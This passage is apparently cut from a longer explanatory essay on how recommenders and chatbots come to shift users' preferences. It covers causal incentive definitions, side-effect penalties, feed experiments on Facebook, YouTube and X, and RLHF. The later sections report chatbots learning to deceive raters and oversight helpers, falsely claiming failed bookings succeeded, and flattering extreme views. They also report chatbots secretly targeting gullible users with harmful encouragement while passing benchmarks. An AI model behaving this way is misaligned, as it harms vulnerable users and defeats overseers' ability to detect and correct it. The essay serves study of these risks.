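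The path-specific objective therefore changed only the score used in that comparison. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and held them at values that the recommender's choices couldn't affect. They tried three ways of choosing those values.

| Version | Interests used to score the recommender |
|---|---|
| Fixed state | Those the users had at the start |
| Policy baseline | Those they would have had if a recommender had picked articles at random |
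| State baseline | The starting interests, with each type's favourite topic growing slightly more popular at every step |

All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary population-based training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Users' loyalty changed about as fast as under ordinary training, as intended, because the designers had not classed loyalty as delicate.

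Users' interests still drifted under all three versions. They drifted even when the recommender chose articles at random, because users grew fonder of whatever they saw. In this environment, an accurate recommender serves users better but also changes their interests faster, because it shows each user the same topic again and again.

The results for context swapping, which moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step, show the same link. At first, swapping slowed learning and users' interests drifted less, so it would have appeared to work in a shorter experiment. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and by the end users' interests had drifted further than under ordinary training.

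The experiment supports the objective in one respect. Drift fell while accuracy stayed about the same, so the extra drift under ordinary training must have come from the incentive. But the rule that people grow fonder of what they see was an assumption, so the experiment can't show how unstable real readers' interests are. Farquhar and colleagues also couldn't say how much harm the remaining drift did. In their ice-cream example they had calculated a corrected score that penalised harm, but they couldn't do so here because they did not know which changes in users' interests would be good.

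### Posts that readers like and that also radicalise them

In the simulation, every article changed its readers in the same way. The danger is greater when the highest-scoring posts are also the most harmful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who, given her current world-view, is most interested in the content that would radicalise her. They call such effects *incentivised side effects*.

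The following numbers are invented. A site can show three kinds of post to a reader with moderate views.

| Reader | Measured post | Fiery post | Incendiary post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Radicalised | 20% | 80% | 70% |

The percentages are her chances of clicking. Measured posts do not change her views. Each fiery post has a 10 per cent chance of radicalising her permanently, and an incendiary post is certain to do so.

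Suppose a site is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of a user's original, moderate views. Over thirty posts, the model predicts 12 clicks if all are measured, 9 if all are incendiary and 15 if all are fiery, so the site shows her only fiery posts. Each fiery post has a 10 per cent chance of radicalising her if she is still moderate. The chance that she is radicalised by the end is therefore 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent, although radicalising her adds nothing to the site's reward.

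The frozen model did remove the incentive. If the site were rewarded for real clicks, it would start with one incendiary post, which gets fewer clicks, and then show her fiery posts for the rest of the episode. That plan yields 0.3 + 29 × 0.8 = 23.5 clicks. The frozen model rules out that first post but keeps the fiery ones.

### The flaming mace

In the radicalised reader's case, the system has an accurate model of what she would click on if her views had stayed the same. In *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue that a system may be unable to learn such a model when the variable designers want to protect is closely tied to others. They criticise the recommender with a frozen model of opinions and describe a similar problem in an online game.

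A video game's operator uses a program to pick opponents for new players. The program can sell expensive items by matching a newcomer with a skilled player who carries one, a method Armstrong and Gorman found in a patent. The newcomer loses, credits the item for his opponent's win and buys one. To remove the program's incentive to change the newcomer's preferences, its designers score each match by what he would buy if he still ranked the items as he did before the match, with everything else as it actually turned out.

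This works if the program is choosing between an opponent with a plain longsword and an equally good opponent with a flashy, overpriced sword. The newcomer learns from either opponent that swords are useful. If he kept his original ranking, which rates the two swords as equally good, he would buy the cheaper one whichever opponent he met, so the program gains nothing by picking the opponent with the flashy sword.

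In a variant of this example, a flashy mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace is as effective as the longsword but takes different skills. A newcomer who loses to a mace learns how to use maces and also comes to overrate them.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's skill | Player's ranking | What he buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords | Original | Longsword |
| Mace | Maces | Prefers the mace | Mace |
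| Mace | Maces | Original | Nobody knows |

The program needs the last row to compute its score, but that row never occurs. Its records fit two explanations equally well. Players may buy the mace because they overrate it. If so, a player with his original ranking would buy the longsword, and the correction works. Or players may buy the mace because they have learned to use it. If the program uses this second explanation, it predicts that a player will buy the mace whatever his ranking, so it keeps choosing the opponent with the mace and manipulates players just as it did before the designers changed its score.

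Armstrong and Gorman state the general condition in terms of *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable tells you about another. If a player's skill reveals a lot about how he ranks the weapons, the program can use it as a stand-in for the ranking. Holding the ranking fixed may weaken the link between manipulative choices and high predicted spending, but they see no general reason to expect the link to disappear.

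Estimating a direct effect from the news site's data can run into the same difficulty. The calculation uses the click rate for political posts among calm readers. If political posts stir up every reader who sees them, the data include no calm readers from whom to estimate that rate.

More data may help, because there are usually a few exceptions. Perhaps one player is an artist who doesn't notice how the weapons perform and buys the mace for its looks. His original ranking is intact, so he supplies the missing row. But the program would then choose everyone's opponents based on what he did, and Armstrong and Gorman think its behaviour would become unpredictable.

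A commenter on their post suggested treating what the player learns the same way as his ranking, and scoring purchases as if neither had changed. This removes the stand-in. But each variable designers protect also makes the program worse at increasing sales, and the commenter remarked that if the aim is to weaken the program, one might as well pick opponents at random.

### Three definitions of an incentive

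The researchers who developed the path criterion partly agreed with this criticism, replying that an agent may still influence a variable it has no incentive to control, especially if the variable is statistically tied to utility. Carey and colleagues had used the term "control incentive" in 2020, and Everitt and colleagues had already renamed it an *instrumental* control incentive to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was worse than a side effect, because the system can learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

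Other definitions count side effects. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), includes an extended version of *Agent Incentives*, written with Everitt and others, that adds the *impact incentive*. This covers an agent's influence on a variable, whether that influence helps the agent gain utility or is only a by-product. Cutting the arrow from a reader's views to the reward doesn't rule out an impact incentive on those views, because the site's posts still affect them.

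Carroll and colleagues' definition of the incentive to influence also includes side effects. It applies only to the person's reward functions, tracked over many steps, whereas impact incentives can concern any variable in a causal diagram.

We can apply the three definitions to the site with the fiery posts by treating its whole plan as one decision and comparing a reader exposed to that plan with one the site has left alone.

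| What the site earns reward for | Instrumental control incentive on her views | Impact incentive on her views | Incentive to influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks predicted from her original views | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but moderate readers click on only 35% of fiery posts | No | No | No |

In the last row, the site's objective favors measured posts, which leave her as she was. The objective is the same as in the row above, so her safety comes from what she likes.

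Carroll and colleagues show how broad their definition is with an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible (maximising *entropy*). The best policy picks every action with equal probability, regardless of the person. If these random actions happen to change her reward functions, then under their definition the objective still creates an incentive to influence her. On the site, such a system would show an incendiary post one time in three and would almost certainly radicalise a moderate reader within thirty posts.

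Many people would hesitate to call this an incentive, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work would call it an accidental side effect. They chose the broader definition because successful optimisation changes the person either way. The narrower definition is more useful for finding the cause, since designers can use it to identify which path to cut. But a designer who checks only for an instrumental control incentive would approve the site in the second row.

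Even the broader definition can miss harm, because it counts an incentive only when every optimal policy changes the person. If a moderate reader clicked on 40 per cent of both measured and fiery posts, showing her measured posts would be one optimal policy, so there would be no incentive to influence her. Training could still produce a system that shows her fiery posts, because both policies would score the same.

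### Are unintended effects milder?

Defenders of these objectives can reply that a system does much more harm to people's preferences when it is rewarded for changing them, because it then searches for the most effective ways to do so. An indifferent system finds those ways only by coincidence.

An example from the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post supports this reply. A site offers a visitor five posts in a row, and he leaves as soon as he declines one. He follows a link to a post about cats half the time. He follows the first link to a post about pandas only 40 per cent of the time, but if he reads that post, he comes to like pandas so much that he follows every later panda link. On average, five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks and five panda posts get 5 × 0.4 = 2. A system with an incentive to change his tastes therefore shows him pandas. A system that ignores the change in his tastes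 calculates as if he followed every panda link 40 per cent of the time. It expects only 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it shows him cats and leaves his tastes unchanged.

This works because the posts that change him are ones he doesn't much like beforehand. The same commenter pointed out that if the site has only posts that change people's opinions, it will influence them whichever posts it chooses.

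When the posts that readers like are also the ones that change them, the difference between the two sites is smaller. The site that counts real clicks radicalises its reader with the first post, so she is already a radical when she sees the other 29. The site with the frozen model radicalises her more slowly, but on average she is still a radical for about 20 of the 30 posts.

The comparison depends on how strong the side effect is. If each fiery post had a 1 per cent chance of radicalising her, the frozen-model site would have only a 26 per cent chance of doing so over thirty posts, while the other site would still do it at once. Over 300 posts, the frozen-model site's chance would rise to 95 per cent. Small side effects add up because the system keeps choosing the same posts, which keep pushing her the same way.

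An indifferent system can even do more harm than one with an incentive to influence preferences. In the invented clickbait example, a recommender that counted real clicks and looked two steps ahead showed the reader ordinary articles, because losing her trust would reduce later clicks. A recommender that scores every step by the habits of a trusting reader always chooses clickbait. It predicts 8 clicks over ten steps but gets 3.5, as the one-step recommender did. The first recommender had an incentive to protect her trust because its later clicks depended on it. Scoring by fixed habits removes that incentive along with any harmful ones.

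Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their version of this example. Scoring by initial preferences favours clickbait at every step, while real-time reward favours ordinary news until the last step.

They also question the general claim that side effects are milder, and cite the simulated recommender of Farquhar and colleagues as evidence that many real domains are unstable. That reads too much into the simulation, because its rules guaranteed some drift. The simulation does show that a state can be unstable even when the designers' objective works as intended. The reply is plausible where people's present tastes have little to do with what would harm them, but weak where the two are linked.

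### Penalising the change itself

An indifferent system doesn't react when people's preferences drift in harmful ways, so designers might add a penalty to its score. *Side-effect penalties* deduct points when a system changes parts of the world, for whatever reason, and researchers have proposed versions that penalise a recommender for shifting its users' preferences.

A large enough penalty would protect the reader of fiery posts. Suppose the site still earns reward for predicted clicks but loses 5 points if she ends up radicalised. Fiery posts then score 15 − 5 × 0.96 = 10.2 and measured posts score 12, so the site shows measured posts. With a penalty of 2 points, fiery posts would score about 13.1 and the site would keep showing them. Designers therefore have to decide how many clicks should offset the harm of radicalising someone, which is the kind of judgement the path-specific objective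 was meant to spare them.

The penalty also puts back a path that the frozen model had removed:

posts → later views → penalty

By the path criterion, the site can again have an instrumental control incentive on her views, this time because it gains by keeping them as they are. Suppose the designers penalise any departure from her starting views, and her neighbours persuade her to support a new bypass. The site can avoid a 5-point penalty by talking her out of it, and will do so if it loses fewer than 5 predicted clicks by doing so. An indifferent site would have no reason to interfere.

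Designers can reduce this problem by penalising the site only for differences between her views and the views she would have had without it. If their forecast of those views includes the neighbours' influence, the site loses nothing when she changes her mind. If the forecast leaves that influence out, the site is penalised for her new opinion and gains by steering her back towards the forecast. A path-specific objective would not give the site this incentive, even if the forecast were wrong.

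The strictest version allows no departure at all. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that maximises real-time reward but permits only policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have if the system had done nothing:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[U_{RT}\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

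Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The rule protects Bob from conspiracy theories and Derek from a life as a poet that he would come to hate. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

On the news site, a fiery post with a one-in-a-million chance of radicalising the reader would break the rule, because even that small chance changes the probabilities on the left-hand side. An article that corrected her mistaken belief about the bypass would also break it, if she would otherwise have kept that belief.

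## How much do people's preferences shift under systems that are not trying to shift them?

Farquhar and colleagues conjectured that competing influences keep political beliefs fairly stable, but their simulation couldn't test this. Experiments on people give some idea of how far it holds. None of the experiments described below compares a system that gains by changing people with one that doesn't. They measure how much people change when they see a rating, use a feed or write with an AI assistant, whatever the reason for the change.

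### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

Many sites show customers a prediction of how much they will like something. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), the earliest of these studies, reports three controlled laboratory experiments on how such predictions affect people's own judgements. Two of the experiments used television programmes and measured people's preferences immediately afterwards. The displayed prediction worked as an *anchor*, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. The effect was continuous and linear over a range of distortions, so a prediction that was twice as far off moved ratings about twice as much.

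The laboratory system had no incentive to change anyone's ratings. The linear effect suggests that small, accidental prediction errors also move ratings, but by less. Developers who train a frozen preference model on ratings that people gave while seeing an older system's predictions will therefore build some of that system's errors into the model.

Because the researchers asked straight away, their results can't show whether people's tastes changed or only their reports. The difference matters over time. Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars if she saw no prediction. The site displays 4, and her rating moves 30 per cent of the way, to 3.3. The site records this and displays 3.3 for the next programme of the same kind. If only her report changed, she gives that one 3.09, and the error soon becomes negligible. If her taste changed, she gives it 3.3 and keeps giving similar programmes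 the same rating.

A different kind of experiment gives some reason to think such effects can persist. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could revise their own. They changed their answer on about 33 per cent of the trials where the AI disagreed and on 0.3 per cent of those where it agreed. Working with a biased AI also made people's own judgements more biased. But these were perceptual judgements, and tastes in television may not shift in the same way.

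### Turning off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

Much larger studies have tested political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

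In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), the researchers reduced what users saw from sources that shared their politics, and attitudes again stayed put. A third experiment, which reduced reshared posts, had the same result, according to a summary in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

Large changes in what people read did not change their opinions, which seems to support the conjecture. But the first of these experiments replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for the treatment group, so it tested what happens when an algorithm stops. The algorithm may never have changed anyone's opinions, or it may have changed them earlier in a way that a few weeks or months without it could not undo.

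### Twenty-three minutes on an imitation of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the effects of added exposure to slanted recommendations. They built a video site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States. In the first three, each participant began with a "seed" video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. A balanced version of the site offered two videos from each side, and a slanted version offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. The researchers took the videos and recommendations from YouTube but set the slant by a fixed rule, so the system was not rewarded for changing anyone's mind.

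People spent an average of about 23 minutes on the site. They answered questions on the policy about a week before and again straight afterwards, and Liu and colleagues combined the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Nearly all the effects of the slanted version on this index were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, where conservatives shown slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 more conservative than those shown balanced ones, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. For scale, the index would shift by 0.04 if 16 per cent of people moved one step on every five-point question.

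The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations grow steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed at one level or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect. Liu and colleagues also did not find that YouTube's actual recommendations became more extreme. On average, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

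Liu and colleagues defend the length of their sessions by comparing them with persuasion experiments published in the same journal over the previous decade, which had a median exposure of 101 seconds. Many of those experiments found strong effects. But the two versions of the site didn't produce very different viewing. Compared with the balanced version, the slanted version raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Over four choices, 12 points is about half a video. The experiments are strong evidence that slanting the selection of videos has little effect in one session, but weaker evidence about the effects of one-sided viewing.

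Another of their results fits the reasoning behind the conjecture. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned moderates to start with a liberal or a conservative video. Those who started with the conservative video finished slightly more conservative than the others if the recommendations that followed were slanted, but there was no discernible difference if they were balanced. Competing videos may have diluted the influence of the first, though detecting an effect in one group and not in the other is only weak evidence that the two groups differ.

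### Switching X's algorithm on

The clearest effect of a real feed was found on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 its users could choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), working without X's cooperation, paid active US users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one. The study could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, each compared with people who kept their original feed.

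The table shows changes measured in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. On the political questions, positive values mean a shift toward more conservative or more pro-Kremlin views.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
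| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| All views on policies and current news combined | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | −0.004 | 0.002 |

Every change in the middle column except the last is statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. In the raw data, 40.9 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed held anti-Zelensky views, compared with 33.4 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

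Gauthier and colleagues think the difference between on and off arises from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists, and people who moved to it became more likely to follow such accounts. If they had then gone back to a chronological feed, posts by conservative accounts would have filled 9 percentage points more of it than of the feeds of people who had never left, an increase of 60 per cent. On this account the path runs

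feed → accounts followed → later posts → opinions

and turning off the algorithm removes only the first link. This would explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found nothing.

The reason for this asymmetry isn't certain. People who had opted for the chronological feed were on average older and better educated, and used X more often. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, might explain part of it. Gauthier and colleagues observed that people who had already used the algorithm didn't change back without it, but they didn't survey users newly switched to it after the seven weeks to see whether their opinions lasted.

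It is also unclear whether the algorithm had any incentive to push opinions to the right. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, as expected from a feed that selects for engagement. The conservative tilt could be a by-product of that selection, and an earlier study found a tilt to the right when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company. But Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects can depend on the owner's preferences. The experiment measured the effect of the whole system, including any effect that somebody intended.

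A feed can also change the mix of influences people face. Posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27 per cent more often. A recommender can weaken some competing influences even if it gains nothing when its users' views change.

The findings also matter for the choice of baseline. A designer might use what people want on a chronological feed to estimate what they would want without the system, but if they have already used the algorithm, that estimate still reflects the accounts it led them to follow. Studies of leaving the platform altogether have had different results. In one experiment, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised.

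Hostility to the other party is the best example of an attitude that a system's ordinary operation leaves alone but deliberate action can change. X's algorithm had no detectable effect on it over seven weeks. In another experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed, and this changed how people felt about the other party. Farquhar and colleagues designed their objective for this kind of case.

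### Writing assistants

Writing assistants draft sentences that people then present as their own. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study in which 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on political propositions as a rating, some bullet points and a full paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph from one of these. When asked to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected what they thought, participants made changes only 23 per cent of the time, and most were minor.

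This does not show that anyone changed their mind, since the outcome measured was the opinion people put forward. But it matters for systems that learn from what people write. If a company builds a frozen record of someone's preferences from text that an AI drafted and the person approved unchanged, the record may contain opinions that the AI supplied.

Other experiments have measured attitudes directly. Scientific American reported on a 2026 study in which people who saw biased autocomplete suggestions moved towards the AI's position. They tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own thinking. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and others afterwards, but neither warning helped, according to Mor Naaman, who worked on the study.

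Interviews suggest that people may not notice an AI system's influence because they feel in control. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) felt this way throughout while writing with an opinionated assistant, even when they accepted its suggestions. One participant who disagreed with the assistant accepted a few suggestions anyway, while thinking about how to delete them. Several acknowledged that accepting suggestions could take a text in a direction they had not planned.

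The design comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the writers' answers in a survey afterwards. Most participants did not notice the bias, and the effect appeared again with a second topic, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). The team was then still investigating how long the effect lasted.

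These assistants are a borderline case because the researchers gave them a view to express, but the assistants did not learn from whether users adopted it, and they pushed every user in the same direction. A commercial model that favoured one side of a question would have the same structure, even if nobody had intended the slant. The experiments therefore suggest that a system with no incentive to change opinions can still shift them in a single session, at least on topics like these.

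### Slow drift

Suppose one session with a recommender moves a person's attitude by 0.002 on the YouTube study's index. That is a tenth of the smallest effect which even the most sensitive of the experiments could reliably detect, so they would almost certainly miss it. What happens over a year of daily sessions depends on how much of the accumulated shift survives from one day to the next. If s is the shift per session and r is the fraction that survives, the total after n sessions is

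$$s \cdot \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

If half of the shift survives each day, the total never exceeds 0.004, which is negligible. If 99 per cent survives, the total reaches about 0.19 after a year, several times the largest effect of slanted recommendations that Liu and colleagues found. A survey straight after the session would give the same result in both cases, so researchers would have to follow up with people later to measure r, the fraction that survives each day.

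Longer experiments compare two groups, so they cannot detect drift that both groups share. If a chronological feed and an algorithmic feed made people angrier at the same rate, the measured difference would be zero. Liu and colleagues mention a similar limit. Their experiments held the supply of videos nearly fixed, but on a real platform, producers respond to what gets recommended, which changes what everyone can watch.

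The X experiment suggests that a better design would randomise people before they are first exposed to an algorithm and keep surveying them after the exposure ends. Experiments on established users may begin after much of the change has happened.

### Susceptible minorities

A small average shift can also include large changes in a few people. If 2 per cent of viewers moved by half the length of the YouTube study's index and nobody else moved, the average shift would be 0.01, below what the experiments could reliably detect. On a platform with 2.1 billion monthly users, 2 per cent is 42 million people. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, political interest or YouTube use, but they say they cannot rule out a small, highly susceptible group. They also had trouble recruiting enough people for such long sessions, which suggests that a much larger experiment of the same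 kind would be hard to run.

Opposite effects on different users can also cancel out in an average. A recommender that moved left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right by the same amount would have an average effect of zero. Liu and colleagues avoided this by analysing liberals, moderates and conservatives separately.

On X, the overall shift seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, an average for the whole population can understate the effect on people who already lean the same way as the feed. For example, if half of the participants did not move at all, the other half moved by about 0.24 standard deviations, twice the average. Small groups matter even more for chatbots that learn from user feedback, because training can teach a chatbot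 to treat susceptible users differently.

### Tastes and political attitudes compared

Laboratory experiments provide good evidence that showing people a predicted rating shifts the ratings they give, and that larger prediction errors shift them more. This is evidence against assuming that tastes, as recommenders measure them, are stable. The experiments don't show that people's enjoyment changes for long, and a rating of a television programme is a much smaller thing than an interest built up over years of recommendations. A designer who treats tastes as stable is making an assumption that these experiments did not test.

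The evidence on political attitudes is better, and the results differ by type of attitude. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not shift during seven weeks on X, and polarisation did not detectably change in the Facebook and Instagram experiments, so the conjecture holds for these attitudes over weeks. It holds less well for opinions on current events and policy priorities, which moved by about a tenth of a standard deviation when people started using X's algorithm and showed no sign of moving back among people who stopped. The shift is modest, but an ordinary commercial feed produced it. Deciding whether it is bad requires judgements about politics that Farquhar and colleagues wanted designers to avoid making.

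## Can the incentive be removed from language models trained on human feedback?

The writing assistants that shifted people's opinions in experiments were not rewarded for doing so. Commercial chatbots could be, because their developers train them partly on how people rate their replies, and a reply can change the opinions of the person who rates it.

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers ask paid raters which of two replies to a prompt is better, then use the answers to train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which replies people will prefer. Finally, they train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

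### A diagram of feedback training

In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues draw a causal diagram of a system that learns from human ratings. Leaving out the reward model for the moment, and adding the training step, its main path is

reply → rater's beliefs, mood and preferences → rating → update to the chatbot

A rater reads a reply before judging it, so the reply affects her state of mind, which affects the rating. Training maximises the rating, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on everything between the reply and the rating, including her state of mind. This holds even for a single question and answer, though Ward and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in longer interactions.

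Beliefs matter more here than they did for recommenders. A summary can earn a high rating by sounding credible, even if it leaves out the main points. The rater's preferences haven't changed, but she now believes something false about the summary.

One proposed remedy, *scalable oversight*, gives the rater an AI helper that points out errors and attempts at manipulation. Ward and colleagues note that this may make the rater harder to fool, but the chatbot's reply still reaches her and can still influence her. The chatbot also gains an incentive to deceive the helper. Similarly, tools that show the rater what is happening inside the network give the chatbot an incentive to disguise its internal workings.

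### Whose preferences does feedback training use?

Carroll and colleagues compare common training methods with the objectives in their DR-MDP framework. The answer depends on what counts as a step. If each step is a token (a word or part of a word), ordinary RLHF is most like the *final-reward* objective:

$$U_{FR} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\theta_H$ is the rater's state after the last step. Her opinion shifts as she reads, and she judges the whole reply by the opinion she holds at the end. An authoritative opening can therefore raise the score of everything that follows it.

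In Bob's case, final reward is worse than real-time reward. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the influenced Bob judges all of them, for a total of 100H, while leaving him alone scores 10H. The system therefore converts him at any horizon, not only at horizons of three steps or more. Carroll and colleagues call final reward a carte blanche for influence.

They make similar comparisons for other ways of training a chatbot.

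| What developers do | One step | Whose preferences score it |
|---|---|---|
| Have raters compare finished replies | A token | The rater's after reading (final) |
| The same | A whole reply | The rater's for that reply (myopic) |
| Have users rate every reply, then maximise the total over a conversation | A whole reply | The user's at each reply (real-time) |
| Have users rate the conversation at its end | A whole reply | The user's at the end (final) |
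| Learn a user's preferences first, then train on long simulated conversations | A whole reply | The user's at the start (initial) |

The first two rows describe the same training and differ only in whether the influence happens between steps or within one. The setup in the last row may become more common as developers train chatbots over longer conversations. It has the problems of the initial-reward objective, including lock-in.

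Carroll and colleagues call these comparisons informal and assume that the conversation reveals enough about a person's state of mind, that different people change in the same ways, and that training covers enough kinds of people. Where these assumptions fail, the reward model blends the judgements of many raters in many moods, in proportions that nobody chose. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider their table a favourable reading of current practice. They also point out that a paid rater usually reads someone else's conversation, so the direct incentive is to influence the rater, not the user.

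### What a frozen reward model inherits

In the usual version of RLHF, developers freeze the reward model before they train the chatbot on it. No person reads the replies during that stage, so a reply cannot affect the reward by changing anyone's state of mind. By the criterion in *Agent Incentives*, the chatbot has no instrumental control incentive on the raters' preferences.

But raters read the replies before comparing them, so the replies can influence the ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters give an honest answer 6 out of 10 and a flattering one 7 because the flattery has put them in a good mood. In their ordinary mood, they would have given the flattering answer 5. The reward model learns the scores of 6 and 7, so training teaches the chatbot to flatter. Freezing the reward model stops the chatbot from gaining by influencing raters in new ways, but it preserves the gain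 from any influence already reflected in their ratings.

People rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, so their ratings may already reflect the reply's influence on them. Everitt and colleagues' frozen click model is less exposed to this problem. A reader clicks on a post before reading it, so designers can hope to record her choice before the post changes her preferences. As with the click model, refitting the reward model on ratings of the latest chatbot's replies would again let the system's influence on people affect its reward.

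Some developers also train models on feedback from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love" reactions to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1 per cent of its messages get one. Training combines this reward model with one for helpfulness, based on expert ratings, and a third that penalises harmful replies to offset any bias towards unsafe behaviour in the reactions.

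### Chatbots trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used four settings to test what happens when a chatbot learns from users who sometimes reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and labelled especially good or bad conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these labels, let it talk to more users and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

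| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes to hear support for it | To encourage the user |
| Booking assistance | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim that the booking worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user goes ahead |
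| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The objectives discussed so far would affect the four settings differently, because the settings involve different causal paths. This is an inference from the objectives' definitions, as Williams and colleagues did not test them. In action advice, a user who goes ahead with the action has a good experience and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. That gain comes from a change in the user, so an objective that held the user's mood and choices at a default would remove it. In booking assistance, the gain comes from the user's false belief. In therapy talk and political questions, the user wanted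 the reply before the conversation started. Scoring the reply by her original preferences gives the same high rating, so removing the incentive to change her would not help.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to do this even when it wasn't told that the gameable users were gullible.

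Training favours a chatbot that encourages gameable users and gives everyone else sound advice. Suppose 2 per cent of conversations are with gameable users, who approve only of encouragement, and all other users approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice wins approval in 98 per cent of conversations, and one that encourages everyone wins it in 2 per cent. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of wins approval in all of them. This gains only 2 percentage points over giving everyone sound advice, but nothing in the ratings counts against it.

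Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The scores often barely changed even when all users in training had been gameable, and when only 2 per cent had been, they were no different from the original model's. The researchers also let a chatbot reason in a hidden scratchpad before it replied. There it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, but quite often it also showed that it was willing to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own good. Its messages to users did not reveal this. Williams and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its replies.

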